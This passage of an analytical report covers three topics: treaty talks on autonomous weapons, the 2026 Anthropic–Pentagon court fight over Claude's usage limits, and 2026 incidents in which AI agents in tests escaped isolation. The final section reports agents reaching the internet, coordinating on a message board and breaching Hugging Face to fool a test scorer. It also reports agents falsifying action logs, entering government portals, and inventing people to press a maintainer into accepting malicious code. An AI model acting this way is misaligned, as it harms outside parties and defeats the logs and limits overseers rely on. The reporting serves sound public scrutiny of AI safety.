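Enemark's reason for treating people differently from equipment is that a soldier must judge who is carrying a rifle and why, as well as recognise the weapon. A sensor may recognise the rifle's shape but could fail to distinguish a farmer guarding sheep from a fighter preparing an ambush.

The main argument against a ban on targeting people is that machines might make fewer mistakes than frightened or angry soldiers, so a ban could lead to more deaths. The American government makes a similar humanitarian case for autonomy. Enemark replies that even if each strike were more accurate, faster attacks and counterattacks could lead to more violence overall. He also warns against using soldiers' past conduct as the benchmark, because if soldiers behaved worse in future, the standard for machines would fall too. He acknowledges that all such forecasts,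 including his own, are hard to test, so the case for a ban depends heavily on whether killing a person requires human judgement as a matter of principle.

Even a strong treaty of this kind would cover only weapons, as the Pentagon's directive does. The deleted rule on reviewing AI-identified targets came closest to addressing agents that recommend targets to commanders.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

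The convention's 128 member states met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the members start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The proposal had wide support. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. That is about 84% of the UN's 193 members. But the committee decides by majority and its resolutions are not binding, while the convention works by consensus. If each of the convention's 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none objected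 would be only 28% (0.99^128).

Russia led the opposition. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and its objection pushed the discussions into an informal format, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Russia also argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, the Russian news site The Insider reported.

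That argument is partly right. A commander who sends a radar-attacking munition over a crowded town may already be breaking the law. But existing law does not specify how much the commander must know about the weapon, or whether someone must be able to stop it. A new protocol could settle both points in advance, whereas a court would usually consider them after someone had been killed.

The United States was also unwilling to commit to binding rules. It proposed that any negotiations last five years, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted one year. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary, diplomats nevertheless told The Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a way to reach consensus. Israel opposed the proposal too, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters.

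Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred an agreement without legal force. Britain's own policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but Britain did not want a treaty that would oblige it to exercise such control. China said it supported, or would accept, a new protocol, but this may commit it to little. Hepworth and colleagues note that when China supported a ban in 2018, its criteria for the weapons concerned were technically and logically implausible.

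The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Its president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The states instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group will develop the text and recommend what legal nature it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open".

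The same consensus rule will apply in 2028, so any opponent can refuse again. Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere by majority, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stricter rules that way, but Russia, the United States and Israel never joined the cluster munitions treaty and could stay out of this one too.

### Replacing control with command

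Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control is the wrong standard for armed forces. They see an "inherent conflict between the concept of control and the principle of autonomy", and find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a demand for control. They also give the familiar practical reasons of jamming and speed.

One proposal would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", in which a machine would take the subordinate's place in mission command. In this practice, which Western armies trace back to Prussia, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leaves them to decide how.

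The contradiction arises largely because they define control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a machine and can intervene. Under the tracking condition, a machine can act alone and remain under control if it responds to the right reasons. Their own proposal also keeps the machine within certified limits and requires it to report, and most people would consider these requirements a form of control. The narrower, practical conflict is that armed forces cannot have both continuous supervision and a weapon that works without a radio link.

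Their invented example shows what happens when the link fails. A robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the robot to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. The robot slows down by itself to avoid raising dust, which adds 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7%. The robot's request for guidance does not get through, and the robot takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards.

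The robot was probably right, since a long wait could have killed the soldier. But it gained more freedom because its radio failed. If armed robots followed the same rule, an enemy could loosen their limits by jamming their radios. Commanders would therefore have to say in advance which limits still apply when contact is lost. For example, a robot might be allowed to take a longer road to the hospital but never to attack outside its assigned area.

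The comparison with human subordinates also has gaps. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, cannot exist with a machine, though they think a commander can have justified confidence in one. They rate machines as suited to the other five principles they examine. Four of these were rated "Yes and No" in a 2020 assessment, and they changed those ratings to "Yes" based on the ambulance story. Because they wrote the story, it can illustrate their idea but cannot show that a real robot would understand a commander's intent.

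An officer who exceeds orders can expect punishment, which deters others. Enemark points out that nobody can meaningfully blame or punish an AI system. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make the decisions that lead to deployment, so a chain of responsibility remains. That is true, but the chain does not show who deserves the blame. A commander who could not have foreseen what the system would do may become a scapegoat, while the cause of the mistake remains in the software.

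Shared training helps a commander predict what a subordinate will do with a vague order. Machines lack this background, but people may assume they have it. Hepworth and colleagues describe a supply robot that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it has bonded with the sergeant, when a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data. Joint exercises would help crews learn such habits, but a software update can suddenly change them. The Cove suggests that armies consider a new legal review whenever an AI system that supports targeting decisions gets an updated or replacement model.

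Human subordinates can also refuse. Soldiers have disobeyed orders for a greater good, and have spared enemies whom the rules allowed them to kill. Designers can give machines a limited version of this. Australian researchers proposed in 2018 that weapons be built to recognise protected objects and signals of surrender, and to hold fire when they detect them. Such a rule, like a missile crew's refusal to turn its keys, can prevent an attack but not start one. However, it covers only what its designers foresaw. An officer who sees children outside an unmarked building can work out that it is a school and refuse to shell it, while the machine would hold fire only if schools were on its list and it recognised this one.

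## Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

If designers can build a machine to decline certain orders, somebody has to decide which ones. In 2026 a dispute over who decides led to two lawsuits between the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on what the armed forces could do with Claude, and the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

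### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a history that the two sides largely do not dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

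Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better test results could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but not the objection to surveillance, which concerns rights.

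On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

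Lin later pointed out that one of these threats treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. The two views are easier to reconcile from the Pentagon's point of view, because a tool that commanders depend on becomes dangerous if it might not work.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The talks continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

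### Opposite rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Legal challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
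| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come first | Could come afterwards, given the urgency |
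| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Michael set out the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Lin concluded that this left only the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic.

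Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public statements. The memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. No one at the Pentagon had called the two exclusions a security risk in the two years they had been in place. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair procedure and exceeded the statute. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

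Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

The majority there took a similar view. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a national security risk. The argument runs as follows:

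1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.
2. Training a model to refuse changes how it functions, so Anthropic "manipulates" its product in the ordinary sense of the word.
3. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive.
4. Restrictions of this kind had already stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would happen in an operation.

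Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But he wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reported. The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

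The judges disagreed over whether the same events showed retaliation. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Timing cannot settle the question, because Amodei's public refusal and the contract deadline fell one day apart. Lin has better evidence in what officials said about the company's rhetoric. The majority can point to the ultimatum of 24 February, which demanded a contract term but not Anthropic's silence.

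### Could a trained restriction disable a weapon?

The two courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its usage policy by technical means. Lin wrote that it cannot, while Katsas called it "able" to do so through training. Both can be right, because Lin was describing a model that already runs on the Pentagon's systems, which does not change, while Katsas was also concerned with how Anthropic trains its models, including those it has yet to deliver. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates.

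A new restriction could therefore cause a failure in battle only if Anthropic trained it into a new model and the Pentagon's tests missed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Suppose a new model declines one in every 1,000 lawful orders of a certain type. A test with 500 such orders would miss this 61% of the time (0.999^500), but a test with 5,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. So testing is a good defence if the testers have thought of that type of order, but a poor one if the refusal appears only in unforeseen circumstances, which are common in war.

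There is little evidence that such a failure has happened. The refusals the government cited most often were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out.

In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might object to the use of its product during a war. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael named nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation. The incident gives the Pentagon some reason to doubt Anthropic as a supplier, but it was not a failure of the model.

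### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about the meaning of "manipulate". The law lists the risks that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Henderson would use the preceding verbs to limit "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

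The list gives the majority some support, because a company can extract data without any malice. But the majority's reading has very broad consequences. As National Law Review notes, a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or because it sends out updates. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show that Congress had different threats in mind.

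On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors even when no hostility or bad motive has been shown, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. News coverage up to 4 December mentions no decision.

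Full courts rarely grant such petitions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

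Until then the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, Freedom Bunker reported. However, RedState, which favours the Pentagon, says Anthropic has permitted weapons development. According to the same CNBC coverage, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

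### Whose intentions should the model follow?

Both sides fear an AI system that does something the responsible person did not intend. Anthropic fears that Claude, acting alone, will pick a target no competent officer would have chosen, while the Pentagon fears that it will decline an order a competent officer has given. They disagree about who is responsible. Anthropic thinks the company that built the model has to answer for its use on tasks the model cannot do, while the Pentagon thinks only the commander answers for the operation.

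Theories of meaningful human control do not resolve who sets the limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the reasons of the people who design and use it, but it gives no rule for when designers and users want different things.

Anthropic considers a model safer if it declines some tasks, but whether it is safer depends on the task. If it refuses to choose a target for a strike, officers can usually choose one themselves later. If it refuses to assign an interceptor to an incoming missile, the missile may land before anyone can take over. In the Pentagon's view, commanders do not fully control a model that declines some tasks. But they can also lose control of a model that never refuses an order, because it may misunderstand one.

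In public, the two sides seemed to want the same thing. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If so, the department would have given up little at the time by agreeing to the exclusions.

The Pentagon's best reason for refusing is that someone has to interpret an exclusion during an operation. Suppose a system built on Claude assigns interceptors automatically and one of the incoming aircraft has a crew. This might be lethal autonomous warfare or ordinary air defence, and the system's operators have a minute to decide which. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He said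 this after the designation, in defence of it, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. If his account is accurate, though, the arrangement was unworkable for air defence, for reasons already shown in Iraq, where every Patriot shot needed the Air Force's permission. The parties could have avoided such calls by agreeing on the exceptions beforehand.

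Anthropic's best reason for insisting is that the government largely decides what "lawful" means. Directive 3000.09 already permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and in a June 2026 memorandum the president ordered the Pentagon to update it. The April targeting doctrine says that the forces may need "completely autonomous systems". A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore agrees to uses that the Pentagon says it doesn't want now but may approve later.

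The D.C. Circuit did not say which fear was more justified. Katsas called it "deeply sobering" both that overly constrained models might fail and that unconstrained ones might invent targets, and concluded that the president and the secretary must weigh these risks. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so this is a strong argument about who directs the armed forces, but a weaker one about what a company must sell. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

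### The terms other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised the same concerns. Under his January memo, any supplier signing a new contract is supposed to accept "any lawful use". OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the government broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called this "safety theater". He had just lost the government's business and OpenAI had just gained some, so his opinion is weak evidence about the quality of the arrangement. What such a layer is worth depends on what it blocks, who operates it and whether the Pentagon can switch it off. Suppliers can limit a model in several places, with different effects on a commander:

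| Limit | Who can change it | Can it stop a task during an operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Clause in a contract | Both parties, by agreement | Only if people obey it |
| Restriction trained into the model | The supplier, by training a new model | Yes |
| Software that monitors the model and can block it | Whoever operates the software | Yes |
| Military policy | The Pentagon | Only if people obey it |

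Anthropic's two exclusions for the Pentagon were set out in a contract clause. Claude Gov's monitoring software could record risk scores but not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause removes only the contractual limit. Its model may still refuse some requests because of its training, so changing supplier does not by itself remove the risk that worried the majority.

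The "all lawful uses" clause changes what happens after a refusal. A supplier that has accepted it has in effect promised to treat an unwanted refusal as a fault and fix it, whereas Anthropic could reply that a refusal to direct an autonomous attack was correct. That possibility is the most reasonable basis for the Pentagon's complaint about trust, and it applies even if Claude is technically no different from its rivals.

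### Is AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is too broad as a claim about all AI. Munitions that home in on radars have worked for decades with narrow software, and their safety depends mostly on where and when people launch them. The claim is much stronger for language models like Claude, which can make mistakes that are hard to predict. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei based the claim on what the company knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

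Two judges who ruled against Anthropic gave this claim some support. At oral argument in May, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant that the Pentagon had reason to distrust Anthropic's product, but unpredictability is also a reason not to let any company's model choose whom to kill.

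Neither ruling depended on an error rate for Claude in choosing targets, and neither court tested the claim. To do so, testers would have to agree on a task, such as telling military lorries from civilian ones in a given region, and on an acceptable rate of error. They would then need enough trials. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below p when (1 - p)^n is 0.05 or less:

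| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without a mistake | Time at 20 field trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 4 years |

Simulations are faster, but they show only how the system handles what their designers put in. The figures also hold only if conditions in war match those in the trials, and an enemy will try to make them differ. A decoy that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy. When a supplier replaces the model, the results for the old one may no longer apply.

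People who fly drones or crew air defences also make mistakes, so testers should put them through the same trials as the machine. If the crews wrongly attack one civilian lorry in 200 and the machine wrongly attacks one in 1,000, the machine's errors are not a reason to keep it out of that task, though there may be other reasons, such as the difficulty of holding anyone responsible.

Testing the Pentagon's fear takes far fewer resources than testing Anthropic's. Testers can measure how often Claude refuses lawful orders by sending it 30,000 written orders and counting the refusals, without any flights. The Pentagon already had the access to do this. Lin noted that the Pentagon's record did not explain why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases or changes in behaviour.

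Anthropic could not gather the evidence on weapons by itself. It knows how it trained the model, but it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no battlefield data. The Pentagon has the data, the test ranges and the crews, but its leaders have publicly committed to fielding AI quickly. Outside testers with security clearances, access to both the model and the data, and no stake in the sale would be more credible than either.

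The Pentagon's own directive requires those who want to field an autonomous weapon to show that it works in realistic conditions. The lack of public evidence therefore counts against using Claude in such a weapon now, and on that point Anthropic's position is close to official policy. But Anthropic's exclusion would have remained in force after a weapon had passed its reviews, unless the company agreed to lift it. A contract could instead have ended the exclusion once a weapon passed a test that both sides had accepted in advance.

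## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Any test of whether an AI system is fit for military use has to give it a chance to misbehave, and in 2026 testers lost control of AI agents in several tests. In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also entered or probed government websites. Unlike Sahoo's invented example of drones slipping out of their commander's control, these agents left records that outsiders could examine.

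### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. The agents used two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, and a more persistent research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

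The trouble had started two months earlier, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tries to get past its isolation and fails |
| 12–26 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another in an internal software service, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices |
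| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the takeover, revoke the agents' access and fix the flaws they have found |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests. Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
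| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It stops the test and informs Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code inside the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, reached some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

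OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided into smaller jobs.

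The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but communication made rare successes matter far more. Suppose one agent in 1,000 can find a way into an outside system. If 1,200 agents work separately, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets in (1 - 0.999^1,200), and on average about one does. If they share what they find, one success can let in all the others. Something like this happened on 11 July, when one agent found a weakness, another confirmed it, and hundreds then dropped their other work to join in.

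Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June, staff who could have stopped the test looked at the activity and let it continue. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how important the message board was. The attack then went on for three days without anyone at OpenAI noticing. It slowed on 12 July because many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

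Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the test and removed the accounts that agents had created. They had a way to stop the test but did not know when to use it, a problem Wiener had worried about in 1960.

### What the agents were trying to do

In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of characters as proof. The test's developers unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw did not provide a way in. Many of the agents on the message board had such tasks.

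Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right string without doing the task. The reasoning they wrote as they worked shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the string, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have cheated in a much simpler way, without attacking Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already recognised that their tasks were impossible, which meant there were no solutions to steal. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report likewise suggests that they expected to find solutions there. Wijk and colleagues' account is better supported for the group as a whole, although individual agents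 may have been looking for answers.

On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. None of the investigators found a plan to gain power or cause damage. Some agents risked crashing their own runs, and so failing their tasks, to get information for the others. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, but it fits Omohundro and Russell's argument that an ordinary goal can give a machine reasons to do things nobody wanted.

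Many of these agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway to help the group. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for several hours, more than 90% joined. The agents' reasoning also shows that a lack of information about people's wishes was not the main problem. In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it is unsure what the human wants, but these agents resemble the machine with faulty goals that Carey described, which learns nothing useful from the human's objections.

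At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% falsified some entries, though only in small tests. They were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a supervisor relying on the same record would also have seen false information. This is a serious problem for any plan to keep a human on the loop by showing them a log.

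The investigators had much better access than outsiders usually get, but they had only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The seven questions they agreed on with the company did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could not run the research model themselves. With more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their rough count of participants is probably right, since it comes from the message board itself. Their conclusions about motive are less certain because they depend on the participating agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what drove the agents' behaviour.

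### Government websites, and whether agents entered a defence system

OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and found other incidents, several involving governments. In June, without permission, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got around the portal's access limits. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company told his government only on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had opened patient records.

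The American cases that became public in September were milder:

- **Census Bureau:** An agent found login details that someone had exposed online and used them to get data. OpenAI acknowledged that it should not have done so, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*.
- **Securities and Exchange Commission:** Agents copied public information from the regulator's websites and shared it on an online forum.
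- **Department of Education:** An agent that appeared to come from OpenAI attempted a simple hack of the civil rights office's website and failed. The research lab Transluce discovered this, as Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported. OpenAI said it was still investigating.

OpenAI said that none of the American incidents was a breach, and the agencies reported no access to private data. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. In the Australian case, the delay was at least ten weeks. A defence ministry that found an intruder in its network could not wait that long to learn whether a foreign government had sent it.

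None of the published accounts describes an AI agent entering a defence system without permission. In the nearest case, Transluce found suspicious activity involving a website associated with the US Navy. Transluce could not show that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and such a website is very different from a network that carries military orders. The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the public knows the names of only a few. Armed forces may also keep such incidents secret.

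At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said Anthropic's Claude Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the general who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. A US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, carried in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had arranged the test together. Mythos identified some weaknesses within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

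The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) called the test a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weak points. Mythos was doing what the agencies had asked, so it did not exceed its authority. The test does indicate that a current model can find flaws in classified systems when given access.

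### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It had told agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents ran on separate virtual machines, but AISI had given them open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

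AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
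| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the volunteer who maintained the project into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI detected unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence that the agents had caused harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

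The percentages are a rough guide at best. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same task, and later agents used them. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were part of a fictional exercise. That uncertainty makes it harder to judge what the agents would do elsewhere, but the volunteer would have suffered the same damage whatever the agents believed.

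AISI had already found that cheating was common in its cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model it had tested sometimes attempted a forbidden or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit to these attempts.

Other AISI tests measured how well models could attack simulated systems. In the institute's May 2026 results, Mythos reportedly completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations, in about 3 of 10. These figures come from Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*, which marked them as awaiting confirmation from the original source.

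If one failed step ended the attempt, the model would have to succeed at each of the 32 steps about 98.4% of the time to complete 60% of its attempts. If defenders reduced the success rate per step to 90%, only about 3% of attempts would succeed (0.9^32). The benefit would be smaller against a real attacker, who can retry a failed step, but a long attack gives defenders many chances to interrupt it.

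In September, AISI published test results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next model. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters, but this time it ran the tests in a simulation. Astra completed an attack on software suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

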